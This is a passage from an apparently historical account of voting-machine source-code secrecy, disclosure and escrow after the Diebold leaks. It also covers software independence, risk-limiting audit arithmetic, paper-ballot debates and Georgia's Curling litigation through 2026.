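After the discovery in Humboldt County, Trachtenberg objected to counting votes with secret code. Computer scientists, vendors and lawmakers had been arguing about such secrecy since the 2003 leak. Their proposals would give outsiders different amounts of access. Anyone may read disclosed source code, but the vendor can still forbid people to copy or change it. An open-source license also lets people change and reuse the code. Under escrow, the vendor deposits the code with a custodian, who shows it only to people authorized by law or contract.

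### How the law protected the code

A trade secret is information that gives a business an advantage because its competitors do not have it. The owner loses legal protection for a trade secret once it becomes public, so vendors had a legal reason, as well as a security argument, for guarding their source code. Hall, the Berkeley researcher who had written about the update flaw in Diebold's machines, examined these rules in a longer paper in 2006. Non-disclosure agreements covered the testing laboratories' results and all their correspondence with vendors. Freedom-of-information laws usually exempted proprietary information, so a citizen could not get the code by asking a state for its copy.

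Even a state that held the code risked having to compensate the vendor for publishing it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court had ruled that the government takes a company's property, and owes compensation, if it reveals trade secrets that the company submitted with a reasonable expectation of confidentiality. Hall therefore advised lawmakers to apply any disclosure rule only to future submissions, and to tell vendors to remove their trade secrets first. Such a rule would not have covered software already in use until the vendor submitted a new version.

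### The memos and *Online Policy Group v. Diebold*

Diebold used copyright to try to stop the spread of its internal e-mails. Someone had copied more than 13,000 of them in early 2003 and put them on the internet. Nelson Chu Pavlosky and Luke Thomas Smith, two students at Swarthmore College, posted the whole archive, and IndyMedia, an online newspaper, linked to it.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act gave Diebold a quick way to get material taken offline without first going to court. The Act protects an internet provider from liability for a customer's copyright infringement if the provider promptly removes the material after the copyright owner complains. Most providers would rather remove a page than risk a lawsuit. If the customer objects, the provider can restore the material, generally within about two weeks.

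Diebold sent such complaints to many providers, and Swarthmore made the students take the archive down. The Online Policy Group, which supplied IndyMedia's internet connection, did not control the newspaper's server, so it could take the link offline only by cutting off the whole newspaper. The group's own provider warned that it might have to cut off the group. The group and the two students sued Diebold. By late November 2003 the company had withdrawn its complaints and promised not to send more, but a federal judge, Jeremy Fogel, still had to decide whether Diebold owed damages.

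Fogel (2004) ruled in *Online Policy Group v. Diebold* that publishing at least part of the archive was fair use, which allows people to copy protected work for purposes such as criticism and news reporting. The students and IndyMedia had used the e-mails to criticize the machines, not to build competing ones. Diebold had no plans to sell the e-mails and never told the court which of them it considered protected. The company might have lost customers because of the publicity, but copyright law is not meant to prevent that kind of loss.

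Under the Act, someone who "knowingly" makes a false claim of infringement has to pay for the harm it causes. No court appeared to have decided what "knowingly" meant here. The plaintiffs argued that Diebold should pay if its copyright claim would probably have failed in court, while Diebold argued that it should pay only if the claim was frivolous. Fogel rejected both tests and asked whether Diebold had known that its claim was false, or should have known if it had taken reasonable care. He decided that "no reasonable copyright holder" could have believed that copyright protected the e-mails about technical problems. Diebold had never sued anyone for infringement, which suggested to him that it had used the Act "as a sword to suppress publication of embarrassing content". According to Internet Library, the Online Policy Group later reported that Diebold had paid the plaintiffs and their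 lawyers $125,000.

The ruling protected people who published evidence of faults in voting machines, but it did not give anyone a right to publish the software. Fogel accepted that some of the e-mails might contain only proprietary code and still have copyright protection, and he did not have to rule on trade secrets.

### North Carolina's escrow law

In the 2004 presidential election, a voting system from UniLect, one of Diebold's competitors, lost more than 4,500 ballots in North Carolina. The state responded with a strict law, which the governor signed on August 26, 2005, according to Plural Policy's *Public Confidence in Elections*.

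North Carolina's *Voting systems* statute (2005) required each vendor to put all software relevant to its system's operation in escrow, along with the design documents and a list of the programmers. The vendor's chief executive had to swear that the deposited code matched the code in the machines. A willful violation was a felony, and the state could also impose a civil penalty of up to $100,000. EFF explained that the state elections board and the chairs of the political parties could have the code examined for weaknesses, but the law did not open it to the public.

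On November 4, the day bids were due, Diebold obtained a temporary court order that shielded it from these penalties. Lyman reported the company's reasons in *Advocates urge adherence to North Carolina voting code review*. Mark Radke, its marketing director, said that Diebold would gladly deposit its own code, as it had in other states, but that it did not have the source code of Microsoft's products and could not list everyone who had written them. He believed that no manufacturer could comply.

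EFF joined the case on behalf of Joyce McCloy, a North Carolina campaigner for verifiable elections, and persuaded the judge to dismiss it. Three days later the elections board certified Diebold anyway. EFF then sued the board for failing to review all the code before certification, and lost. Diebold still could not meet the December 22 escrow deadline and withdrew from the bidding. About 20 of the state's counties already used its machines, according to eWeek's *North Carolina Certifies Voting Machine Vendors*. Diebold offered to help the state revise the law, while ES&S said it would comply with it.

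Diebold's objection was partly sound, because it could not hand over code that belonged to Microsoft. State officials had suggested that vendors could instead tell the board where their suppliers had deposited such code. But the statute did not include this exception, and a company facing felony charges might reasonably have wanted more than an official's assurance. ES&S either accepted that risk or read the law differently.

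According to EFF's lawyer Matt Zimmerman, the board had relied on reports from the federal testing laboratories instead of hiring its own reviewers. Escrow only ensures that a copy of the code exists, and somebody still has to pay experts to read it. The law also required vendors to report promptly any defect in the same system, wherever it had occurred, which might have done more good. Such a rule in California would have covered the fault that deleted Humboldt's ballots. The escrow rule was still in the North Carolina General Statutes (2018) thirteen years later.

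### The second leak

Cheryl Kagan, a former Maryland legislator and critic of the state's voting machines, received an anonymous package with three computer disks on October 17, 2006, three weeks before an election. *Officials Probing Possible Theft of Voting Software in Md* (Barr, 2006) reported that an unsigned letter said somebody had "accidentally picked up" the disks at the state elections board. According to their labels, the disks held source code for GEMS and for Ballot Station, the program that ran Diebold's touchscreens.

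The Washington Post asked Rubin to examine copies of the disks. He and two colleagues could not open the password-protected GEMS files, but the Ballot Station program resembled the code from 2003. Diebold said a knowledgeable scientist would need years to break the encryption on the software. Rubin replied that the files on the Ballot Station disk were not encrypted. State and company officials told The Washington Times (2006) that the disks posed no risk to the November election because Maryland no longer used those versions. Some jurisdictions elsewhere still used that version of GEMS.

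Maryland's deputy elections administrator soon concluded that the disks had apparently been made for RABA's security review in late 2003. Barr (2006) reported in *Computer Voting Disks Likely Made For Testers* that Diebold had asked two testing laboratories, Ciber and Wyle, to send the software to Maryland. Ciber denied being the source of the disks, and Wyle said it was not missing any. Nobody had established how the disks reached Kagan.

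The leak was the second time in four years that Diebold had lost control of its code. If the official was right, the leaked copy existed only because Maryland had arranged a confidential review. Controlled access has this weakness because each new group of reviewers needs a copy, and any copy can be lost or leaked. Felten told Barr that it was "hard to keep a secret like this for a long time".

### The Holt bill and other attempts at disclosure

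Rush Holt, a New Jersey congressman, proposed in 2003 that any citizen be able to inspect a voting system's source code on request. His later bill, H.R. 811, introduced in February 2007, had much more support and also required paper ballots and audits. By the time a House committee approved it that May, the disclosure clause had become a form of escrow.

Under the Committee on House Administration's *Voter Confidence and Increased Accessibility Act of 2007*, an accredited laboratory would hold the software and show it to "qualified persons" who signed a non-disclosure agreement. These were election authorities, parties to election lawsuits and their experts, and anyone studying the system's accuracy or integrity. They could run the software and publish the weaknesses they found, and a vendor could not get an injunction to stop them. Ohio's reviewers got less generous terms later that year.

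The bill excluded commercial off-the-shelf software, which addressed Diebold's complaint in North Carolina. But the exclusion would have covered Windows CE, the touchscreens' operating system. It could also have encouraged vendors to classify more of their systems as ordinary commercial products, as Hall suspected Diebold might have done with its update code.

EFF supported the bill but objected to another change. After pressure from the software industry, the committee had replaced "source code" with "voting system software", a term whose definition did not explicitly include source code. The committee's report tried to correct this, but EFF doubted that a court would find the report sufficient. The bill had 216 cosponsors, almost half the House. ProPublica's *H.R.811* lists the committee's approval on May 16 as the last major action on the bill.

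Wisconsin's legislature similarly weakened a bill that would have let anyone see the code that counted a municipality's votes, amending it to require only escrow. California briefly went further. From March 2004 it required open-source code in any device that read a touchscreen's paper record aloud to blind voters. David Jefferson, a computer scientist who advised the state, pointed out that a device with secret code would only have moved voters' trust from one secret program to another. But the state never defined "open source", and it omitted the requirement from new rules in January 2005.

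### Publication, controlled access or secrecy

The Hopkins researchers favored publishing voting software. Kohno and colleagues argued in 2003 that vendors would develop their software more carefully if more people could examine it. In the news article *How open is open enough for electronic voting?*, Rubin said it was "unconscionable" to hide the workings of voting machines from the public, but he called it a misconception that open source would make them secure. Jefferson objected to secret software on democratic grounds, regardless of whether publication would improve it.

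The Open Voting Consortium, a loose group of activists, computer professionals and academics, wanted fully open-source voting systems. In 2003 it produced a demonstration program that ran on ordinary computers, but by 2006 it was mainly campaigning. According to Hall, federal certification cost $150,000 to $400,000 and applied to a complete system, including equipment and manuals. A group with only a program could not enter the market unless it found a larger company to supply the rest.

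Michael Shamos, who had defended Maryland's paperless machines in court, agreed with his usual opponents that the code should be public. He told Barr that the vendors' claim of trade secrets was "nonsensical" and asked why anyone should complain about a leak if disclosure was a good thing. But he still rejected their main remedy, paper records of votes. Princeton CITP's *Shamos on paper trails* (2008) recounts his argument that officials could not reconstruct an election if they lost the paper, whereas an electronic machine kept a second copy in its memory.

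Supporters of controlled access wanted experts to read the code in private, as RABA had done in its review for Maryland. At a House hearing in March 2007 (Committee on House Administration, *Election Reform*, 2007), Brit Williams of Kennesaw State University proposed background checks, non-disclosure agreements and severe penalties for leaks. He worried that publication would give the code to "everything from teenage hackers to foreign terrorists". Hugh Gallagher, an election consultant, suggested a public reading room where visitors could examine the code under supervision. Hall also recommended starting with qualified experts, provided they published their reports in full.

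The vendors wanted to keep their code from the public. Their trade association, the Election Technology Council, opposed a California disclosure bill in 2006. In an April 2009 white paper on open source, the council warned that publishing a formerly proprietary program would mean "a complete forfeiture of the software's security", according to Princeton CITP's *On open source vs. disclosed source voting systems* (2009). Some lawmakers agreed. In a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2007), one committee member said that making vendors reveal their code would put the system at "high risk of malfeasance". Diebold's public position was softer. Radke said in 2006 that the company would disclose its code if the law required it, but that disclosure would discourage innovation.

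### The arguments and Diebold's record

Diebold's history allows a rough test of these views. The table lists eight of the main flaws in its systems, who reported each flaw, and how long it lasted.

| Flaw | Who reported it | Did they need the source code? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One encryption key for every touchscreen | Jones, 1997 | No, he asked the vendor | Over eight years; still in the newer model in 2006 |
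| Voter cards open to counterfeiting | The Hopkins researchers, 2003 | They had it, but thought an outsider could do without it | At least four years |
| Votes stored in the order people cast them | The Hopkins researchers, 2003 | Yes, to work out the numbering formula | At least four years, despite a partial repair |
| Software updates accepted without a check | RABA, 2004 | RABA had it; Hursti later studied a machine | Nearly four years in Ohio |
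| Unprotected programs on scanner memory cards | Hursti, 2005 | Mostly no; he used manuals, a compiler and some code | At least eight years after a company memo of 1999 |
| Mistakes in the software that ran those programs | California's expert board, 2006 | Yes | About 17 months for most of those in the touchscreen |
| Deleting one batch of ballots could delete another | Diebold, 2004; Humboldt's volunteers, 2008 | The volunteers did not | Over four years in three counties, although a corrected version existed |
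| Deleted ballots missing from the GEMS log | Humboldt County and state investigators, 2008 to 2009 | No | More than ten years |

Outsiders found most of these flaws despite the secrecy. Some of the most serious were in the basic design, and a person could discover them by asking a question, studying a machine or comparing two counts. Secrecy also didn't protect against Diebold's own programmers or anyone else who already had the code.

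The table contains only flaws that somebody found and reported, so we cannot use it to estimate how many attackers gave up because they had no source code. The mistakes that California's board found in 2006 are the best evidence for the vendors' side, because the specialists needed the code to find them. If Diebold had published that code just before an election, attackers might have found the mistakes before counties could install a fix.

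Wagner, who had led that review, took this danger seriously, though he wanted vendors to publish all their code eventually. He told the House hearing that voters who could not see the code were like taxpayers whose taxes the government calculated with a secret formula. But he had read the code of two of the four major vendors, and he predicted that immediate publication could easily reveal serious problems in every vendor's machines, more than anyone could fix in one election cycle. He therefore recommended increasing access over several years. His argument for delay is better than the vendors' because he attributed the danger to poor software and did not treat it as a permanent reason for secrecy.

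Controlled access to source code had a mixed record. Williams told Congress that he had held the source code of every voting system used in Georgia since 1986, which would include the AccuVote-TS. Either he missed the shared key and the weak voter cards, or he found them and Georgia bought the machines anyway. Ciber and Wyle also had access. But the 2007 reviewers, who also worked under confidentiality rules, produced the most thorough studies of Diebold's system.

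Even a good private review may not settle a dispute. In 2006 many voters in Sarasota County, Florida, recorded no choice in a close congressional race. The county used another company's machines. Florida gave the source code to a team that included Wagner, and the team concluded that the software had not caused the missing votes. Williams called the study the most open and professional he had seen in 20 years. But Zimmerman, who represented voters in a related lawsuit, did not accept it because the state had chosen the scope of the review. Wagner said he could understand such doubts as long as people could not choose their own experts. The Holt bill would have largely met this objection by giving both sides in a lawsuit access to the software.

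The commercial argument for secrecy was weak in Diebold's case. The Hopkins researchers had found the program less secure than widely available software, so a competitor would have gained little by copying it. Publication might still have changed the market. Hall thought free software would help small companies enter it, but that lower profits might make large vendors leave.

### What publication could not do

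CounterPunch (2004) supported making the code public but noted that publication does not prove that the machine at the polling place runs that code. People can install a program they trust on their own computers, but not on a voting machine, because they do not control it. If officials rely on the machine to compare its own software with an approved copy, a malicious program can falsely report a match.

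Publication also does not guarantee that anyone will read the code. Brian Behlendorf, a software executive who testified in favor of open source at the House hearing, said that broad inspection was the only widely recognized way to build highly secure systems. How well this works depends on how many qualified people take part. Diebold's files were on an open server for years without any outsider reporting the flaws. Few specialists can afford to read such a long program for free, let alone every later version.

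Publication may still affect how programmers work before anyone reads their code. *Source availability and e-voting*, whose subtitle indicates that its author had changed his mind, argued that programmers who expect outsiders to see their code have a reason to write it clearly.

Diebold was slow to repair the flaws in the Hopkins report, despite the publicity. It repaired the mistakes in the touchscreen's card software faster, after California's board had described them and while Florida was deciding whether to certify the new version. A state that can refuse to approve a system has more influence over the vendor than a critic who has read the code. Repairs also needed new certification, and Hall noted that local officials could not fix a published flaw themselves. He suggested that counties using open code should be ready to postpone an election or switch to hand-counted paper ballots if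 a serious flaw emerged shortly beforehand.

### Australia's eVACS

The Australian Capital Territory, the region around Canberra, had published its voting software before Diebold's leaked. Its legislature commissioned an electronic voting system, eVACS, in 2000 for the 2001 election. Software Improvements, an Australian company, won the contract partly because it offered to release the code under the GNU General Public License, an open-source license. eVACS ran on ordinary personal computers that people used for other work between elections. Hall described it as the first officially commissioned open-source voting system.

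Outside researchers found a bug in the eVACS code and sent a correction to the company, Software Improvements, which wrote its own instead. Only the company's engineers could change the official version, so eVACS had open code but not the open development that Behlendorf recommended. This restriction was sensible because election officials must know exactly which version they have approved, but it meant outsiders had to rely on the company to fix any faults they found.

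Software Improvements later dropped the open-source license for a new version of its voting software because it doubted that the license had a firm legal basis in Australia and wanted to protect its intellectual property. The territory's electoral commissioner said that future versions would have to give the public the same level of access as before. In 2006 Software Improvements was trying to write a license that would let outsiders examine and test the code while the company kept its commercial rights.

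## Paper records and audits, 2004 to 2026

Even when a voting machine's code is published, voters cannot tell whether the machine is running that code. Many opponents of paperless machines therefore wanted a record of each vote that software could not alter, and a routine check of the count against those records. Both safeguards work the same way whether the code is secret, disclosed or open.

### Software independence

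Rivest, a computer scientist at MIT, and Wack, a specialist at NIST, proposed that election officials avoid any system in which an unnoticed software fault could change an outcome undetectably. They named this idea software independence in a July 2006 draft for the committee preparing new federal guidelines (Rivest and Wack 2006). The 2021 federal guidelines adopted it as a rule.

The published version, *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008), explains the test with an imagined adversary who can secretly replace every program in the system. If the adversary could then change the election outcome without fear of detection, the system depends on its software. The adversary also represents honest mistakes that the programmers and the testing laboratory missed. Reading the program doesn't count as detection, because finding every fault in a large program is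 practically impossible.

A paperless AccuVote-TS is not software-independent, because an attacker's program could falsify every record of the votes. The AccuVote-OS scanner is software-independent if voters mark their ballots by hand, although its software was no safer than the AccuVote-TS's. After Hursti's memory card falsified the count in Leon County, the paper ballots still showed the true result. Rivest calls a system strongly software-independent if officials can use such a record to correct the outcome without a new election, and weakly software-independent if they can only discover that something went wrong.

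Software independence describes what the equipment makes possible, so a scanner is still software-independent in a state that never re-examines the ballots. Rivest thought that "no audit" should never be an option, even after a landslide.

Rivest also considered two substitutes for paper. Parallel testing, which Maryland used, would have to be very thorough at every election, and an accomplice posing as a voter could signal to a malicious program that the election was real. Checking that a machine runs the certified version shows only that it has the approved program, which may contain errors. If officials insisted on software-dependent machines anyway, he wanted vendors to publish the source code and submit a formal proof that it was correct. No vendor of the period came close to meeting that standard, which paper records made unnecessary.

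### What a 1 percent hand count can miss

California has required audits since the 1960s, according to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*, and its hand count in the 2000s covered 1 percent. In a county with 500 precincts, that meant five. Suppose the machines had reported wrong totals in five of the 500. The chance that five precincts chosen at random would include at least one of the wrong ones is:

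1 − (495/500 × 494/499 × 493/498 × 492/497 × 491/496) ≈ 0.049

Each fraction is the chance that the next precinct chosen has a correct total, given that all the earlier ones did. The hand count would therefore have about a 5 percent chance of finding a precinct with an incorrect total. The formula comes from *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006). By the same formula, officials would have to count 225 precincts, almost half of those in the county, to have a 95 percent chance of finding an incorrect total.

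Rivest assumed that an attacker would not dare to change more than a fifth of the votes in any precinct. Moving a fifth of the votes from one candidate to another changes the margin by two fifths of the precinct's votes, so an attacker who did this in five precincts of average size could overturn a countywide lead of up to 0.4 percent.

The same hand count is much more likely to catch widespread errors. If 100 of the 500 precincts were wrong, a random sample of five would include at least one of them about two times in three. A fixed percentage makes officials do as much work after a landslide as after a close race, even though a few bad precincts are more likely to change the result of a close race.

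### Risk-limiting audits

In 2008, Philip Stark, a statistician at Berkeley, introduced the risk-limiting audit, in which the number of ballots checked depends on the margin. Officials keep checking randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, or have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. With a limit of 5 percent, the audit has at least a 95 percent chance of correcting a wrong outcome, whether a bug, a careless worker or an attacker caused it. The limit does not mean that the announced result has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, which MIT Election Lab describes as a common misreading.

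The most efficient kind of audit compares individual ballots. The scanner must save a record of how it read each ballot, and officials must be able to find the paper ballot for each record. They first confirm that the records add up to the announced result and that there are no more records than ballots. Then they draw ballots at random, read them by eye and compare each with its record.

Suppose the records show Adams ahead of Baker by 10 percent of the ballots cast, but Baker actually won. One wrong record can add at most two votes to Adams's lead, by turning a vote for Baker into a vote for Adams. So at least 5 in every 100 records must be wrong, and a ballot drawn at random will match its record at most 95 percent of the time. The chance of 59 matches in a row is less than 5 percent. If officials see 59 matches, they have good reason to conclude that Adams won.

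Stark's method requires a few more. Mohanty, Akinyokun and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Indian Elections*, a paper that Stark co-wrote, use a version in which the number of ballots, if all of them match, is:

n = −2γ × ln(α) / m

Here m is the lead as a share of all ballots cast, α is the risk limit and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant γ, 1.03905, is a safety allowance. Without it, a single ballot recorded for Adams but marked for Baker would force a full hand count. With a 5 percent risk limit, the top of the fraction is about 6.23, and dividing that by m gives the number of ballots to sample.

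| Adams's lead | Fewest wrong records if Baker really won | Matching ballots needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 10 | 32 |
| 10% | 1 in 20 | 63 |
| 1% | 1 in 200 | 623 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 2,000 | 6,226 |

The formula is a slightly cautious simplification. The full version in UC Berkeley's *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits* gives 61 ballots for a 10 percent lead and 622 for a 1 percent lead. For the same percentage lead, the sample size doesn't depend on how many ballots were cast, so 63 matching ballots are as convincing in a large state as in a small town.

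Mismatches that favor the reported winner make the sample larger. If the scanner had counted one ballot for Adams that carried no valid vote, the full formula would raise the sample from 61 ballots to 75. If such errors keep turning up, officials eventually count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the announced result.

Many older scanners cannot link a record to a particular sheet of paper. With these scanners, officials can draw ballots at random and see whether Adams leads in the sample, which is called ballot polling. Halving the lead quadruples the number of ballots they must check, whereas it only doubles the number for a ballot comparison. Officials can also compare hand counts of whole batches with the machine's subtotals, but this involves far more paper. Georgia's 2022 audit tallied more than 231,000 ballot cards, and Stark (2023) estimated that a newer method of his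 would have needed about 1,300. Alternatively, officials can create the missing records by rescanning all the ballots on separate equipment, as Humboldt County's volunteers had done.

### Objections to paper

Voting machines sometimes fail to print paper records correctly. Wikipedia's *Electronic voting in the United States* reports trouble with new touchscreens at 40 percent of Philadelphia's polling places in 2019, including jammed paper. In Northampton County, Pennsylvania, in 2023, a programming mistake switched the printed labels of two questions about keeping judges in office. The county gave out ballots to mark by hand, ran out of them and went back to the mislabeled machines. Such failures delay voters and damage confidence, but people can see them in time to act. Keeping enough blank ballots at each polling place is the practical remedy, which Northampton had not done.

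The problem is harder when voters don't read the printout, because the paper itself may then be wrong. This particularly affects ballot-marking devices, which are touchscreens that print a paper ballot for the voter to put through a scanner. Gibson (2026) reports in *The real election tech vulnerabilities in 2026* that studies show voters often miss mistakes on these printouts. Rivest had assumed that enough voters would look, and suggested educating voters if they did not.

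Suppose a malicious program changes 100 printed ballots in a county and one voter in ten notices. Ten people complain and get new ballots, but officials cannot tell whether the machine or the voter made the mistake. The other 90 altered ballots go into the box, and even a perfect hand count will include the wrong votes. An audit can therefore detect a scanner that miscounts ballots, but not a ballot-marking device that prints the wrong choices. For this reason, the researchers and activists Gibson interviewed preferred ballots that voters mark by hand.

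Some voters cannot mark a paper ballot by hand. The National Federation of the Blind had defended Maryland's machines because a blind person could vote on them alone, and a blind voter cannot check a printed strip of paper by sight. One option in NIST's *Report of the Auditability Working Group* was a mixed system in which most equipment would guard strongly against undetectable errors and some would give up that protection for better accessibility. Ballot-marking devices are a better compromise, since they can offer audio and still produce a paper ballot. Security researchers generally want polling places to offer them alongside hand-marked ballots. A blind voter still has to trust the device to print what it read aloud, unless a separate device can read the ballot back. Having some sighted voters use the same machines and check their printouts would help.

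Michael Shamos objected that paper can disappear or be altered. An audit that relies on such paper can confirm the wrong winner or overturn the right one. Mohanty and colleagues call a risk-limiting audit of unreliable paper "security theater". They want officials to establish first that the ballots are complete and intact, by checking seals and custody records and comparing the number of ballots with a count of voters that does not come from the voting system. Rivest pointed out that if an electronic sign-in book keeps no paper record, even the number of voters depends on software.

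Federal law requires officials to keep ballots for 22 months after a federal election, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026), but retained ballots can still be compromised. Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits* notes that partisan officials in states such as Arizona hired unqualified people to review ballots in 2020 and 2021, and that these reviews compromised ballots and machines.

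Paper still has a large advantage over electronic memory alone. Changing 10,000 paper ballots requires physical access to all of them, while a malicious program on one memory card could spread through a county. A state with both paper and electronic records can also compare them, so an attacker has to change both in the same way. Shamos was right that losing the paper records would be serious, but a paperless state already lacks them.

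The cost of checking ballots is modest. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) put the cost of one early audit at 35 cents per ballot audited. Small contests need proportionally more work. In one, auditors had to sample 12 of 16 batches to limit the risk of confirming a wrong outcome to 25 percent. New equipment is the larger expense, especially for places that had already spent their federal money on touchscreens. Hovland, a member of the Election Assistance Commission, told a House committee that states had used federal security grants since 2018 to replace paperless systems.

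### California, Nevada and Maryland

In November 2003 Kevin Shelley, California's secretary of state, ordered counties to phase in touchscreens with a paper record that voters could check. A 2004 state law required all touchscreens to have one by January 2006. Nevada chose Sequoia's machines over Diebold's and in September 2004 held the first statewide election on touchscreens that printed these records. By 2007 many other states had passed paper requirements or were giving up touchscreens.

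Maryland took much longer to switch to paper. The legislature voted in 2007 to require it for the 2010 elections, but the state was short of money and postponed buying the equipment. Maryland did not vote statewide on scanned paper ballots until the April 2016 primary. Voters were still using the AccuVote-TS more than a decade after RABA had endorsed it, with conditions, for a single primary.

### Georgia and *Curling v. Raffensperger*

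Georgia kept its AccuVote-TS machines until 2019, 17 years after its first statewide election on them. In 2017 Donna Curling, other voters and the Coalition for Good Governance, a nonprofit, sued to stop their use. The case became *Curling v. Raffensperger* after Brad Raffensperger took office as secretary of state in 2019. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Opinion and Order* (2025), the system and its software dated from 2002 and the state had not upgraded them.

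Judge Amy Totenberg declined to order Georgia to change its voting system just before the November 2018 election. In August 2019 she barred the state from using its Diebold machines after that year. Georgia had already passed a law in April to replace them and had chosen Dominion as the supplier in July, so her order mainly kept the state from falling back on the old machines if the new ones were late.

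The plaintiffs then challenged the new system, which Georgia has used since 2020. Voters choose candidates on a ballot-marking device, which prints their choices as text and as a QR code, a square pattern that machines can read. The scanner counts only the code, which voters cannot read. The plaintiffs wanted hand-marked ballots. Their expert, Alex Halderman, had reported flaws that could let an attacker change the codes.

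If an attacker changed only the codes, voters would not notice, but a hand count of the printed text would not match the scanner's count. Georgia's new system is therefore an improvement on the AccuVote-TS, provided officials audit the text in the contests that matter. If the attacker also changed the text, only voters who read their printouts could catch it.

After a 17-day trial in January 2024, Totenberg dismissed the case on March 31, 2025. She held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court, because the law did not recognize either an unreadable code or the burden of checking a ballot twice as an injury. They had not claimed that the system stopped them from voting or kept their votes from being counted. She made no findings on whether the system was secure, but wrote that the plaintiffs' work had identified "substantial concerns" about its administration,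 maintenance and security. The Georgia Secretary of State (2025) called the ruling a "resounding vindication of Georgia's elections", but a decision about standing cannot support that claim.

The plaintiffs had more success with the legislature. A 2024 law banned counting votes from QR codes after July 1, 2026, and Totenberg gave the lawsuit part of the credit. But the state did not replace its machines in time. In June 2026 lawmakers postponed the change until 2028, so Georgia kept QR codes for the 2026 midterms (Thanawala and Brumback, 2026, *Georgia’s QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms*). The June legislation also introduced automatic hand recounts in certain races (Ballotpedia, *Georgia enacts legislation extending voting machine deadline, establishing automatic hand recounts*).

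### Paper and audits in 2026

In 2016, paperless machines were still the main equipment in most counties of nine states, including Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. These counties and a handful of other places had 22 percent of voters, according to Declare News' *What Is Meant by the Term ‘Paper Ballots’*. For 2026, the Bipartisan Policy Center expected 96 percent of voters to have a paper record they could check, with 69 percent using hand-marked ballots and 27 percent using ballot-marking devices. The other 4 percent would use paperless machines. Votebeat (2025) cited a higher estimate from the Brennan Center, a policy institute, that about 98 percent of votes in the 2024 election would be on paper.

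Louisiana is the only state that still uses paperless machines statewide. It has tried for years to replace them, but political infighting had held up the purchase, Sherman (2026) reported. By October 2026 the state expected to award a new contract at the end of the year. Sherman wrote that no other state had paperless machines, but weeks earlier Votebeat had listed a handful of mostly rural counties in Texas, Mississippi, Tennessee and Indiana that did. A 2021 Texas law required a paper trail from every machine by 2026, according to the Texas Tribune's *Facing election scrutiny, Texas prepares for Nov. 5 with paper ballots*. Louisiana has less than 2 percent of the country's voters, so the 4 percent estimate fits Votebeat's account better. The estimate may also include some touchscreens with printers, which the Bipartisan Policy Center does not list separately.

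Ballot-marking devices, which produce the weaker kind of paper record, have become more common. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that about 18 percent of voters were due to use them as their main voting method in 2020, a sharp increase from 2018. By October 2026, according to Gibson, roughly 23 percent of registered voters lived in places where these devices were the only equipment for voting in person.

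Audit requirements have spread more slowly than paper records. Fewer than 25 states required audits in 2008, 34 did in 2016, and by 2026 Nebraska was the only state without such a law, though its officials conduct audits anyway. For August 2026, MIT Election Lab counts 36 states that require traditional audits, which check a fixed share of ballots, precincts or machines, and seven that require risk-limiting audits. Another six have piloted risk-limiting audits, and three let officials choose them. Movement Advancement Project's higher figure of 16 states matches the total number that require, have piloted or allow risk-limiting audits.

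The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Errata Note 2024 Policy Survey* (2026) reports that 24 percent of states said they required a risk-limiting audit in 2024. Its other percentages imply that about 38 states answered the question, which would mean about nine required one. Because states may define the term differently when they describe their own rules, MIT's count of seven is the better current figure. Colorado ran the first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017, four years after its first pilot.

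## Voting software after Diebold, 2010 to 2026

### From Diebold to Liberty Vote

Diebold left the American voting business in September 2009, when it sold its election company to Election Systems & Software (ES&S), the country's largest maker of voting machines. ES&S paid $5 million in cash plus a share of the money customers still owed. Diebold had paid about $26 million for Global Election Systems seven years earlier.

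The Department of Justice and fourteen states investigated the sale under antitrust law. In March 2010 the department sued ES&S, saying that the two companies together supplied more than 70 percent of the country's voting equipment. ES&S had to give up what it had bought, and in May it sold Diebold's products to Dominion Voting Systems, founded in Toronto in 2002. Dominion bought Sequoia the next month, which gave it two of the three product lines that California had reviewed in 2007.

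Dominion offered an updated version of the Diebold system, Assure 1.3, which Texas refused to approve. But its main product was ImageCast, a line of scanners and touchscreens with software Dominion had developed itself. Dominion became the second-largest seller of voting machines in the United States, and 28 states used its equipment in the 2020 presidential election.

After Donald Trump lost that election, he and his supporters claimed without evidence that Dominion's machines had moved millions of votes to Joe Biden. Georgia counted its paper ballots by hand and confirmed that Biden had won the state. A hand count would have been impossible a year earlier, when Georgia still voted on the paperless AccuVote-TS. Fox News, which had broadcast the claims, settled Dominion's defamation suit for $787.5 million in April 2023. A month later Dominion's chief executive, John Poulos, said the company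 expected to lose customers and would probably not stay in business. In 2025 Scott Leiendecker bought Dominion and renamed it Liberty Vote. Leiendecker was a former Republican election official from Missouri who led KnowInk, a maker of electronic sign-in books.

### The AccuVote machines that remained

Diebold's AccuVote-OS scanner outlasted its touchscreen in most places, because states that wanted paper ballots could keep it. New Hampshire towns had no other approved scanner until 2023, when the state approved one model from ES&S and one from VotingWorks, a nonprofit. Connecticut, where university researchers had found a way to make the AccuVote-OS miscount votes only on election day, was replacing its machines by 2025.

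It is unclear how many AccuVote scanners were left by the November 2026 elections. It is also unclear whether Diebold made any of the paperless touchscreens that a few rural counties still had, since its competitors sold similar machines. A town that keeps an AccuVote-OS has a scanner with well-known flaws and a dwindling supply of spare parts, but its voters mark their ballots by hand, so officials can still establish the right result if they check the count.

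### The study of Georgia's new machines

Georgia replaced the AccuVote-TS with the ImageCast X, a Dominion touchscreen that prints a paper ballot. In September 2020 the court in *Curling v. Raffensperger* gave the plaintiffs' experts access to one. Alex Halderman, who had worked on the Princeton study of the AccuVote-TS, examined it with Drew Springall of Auburn University. They filed their report under seal in July 2021, and the public could not read it until June 2023.

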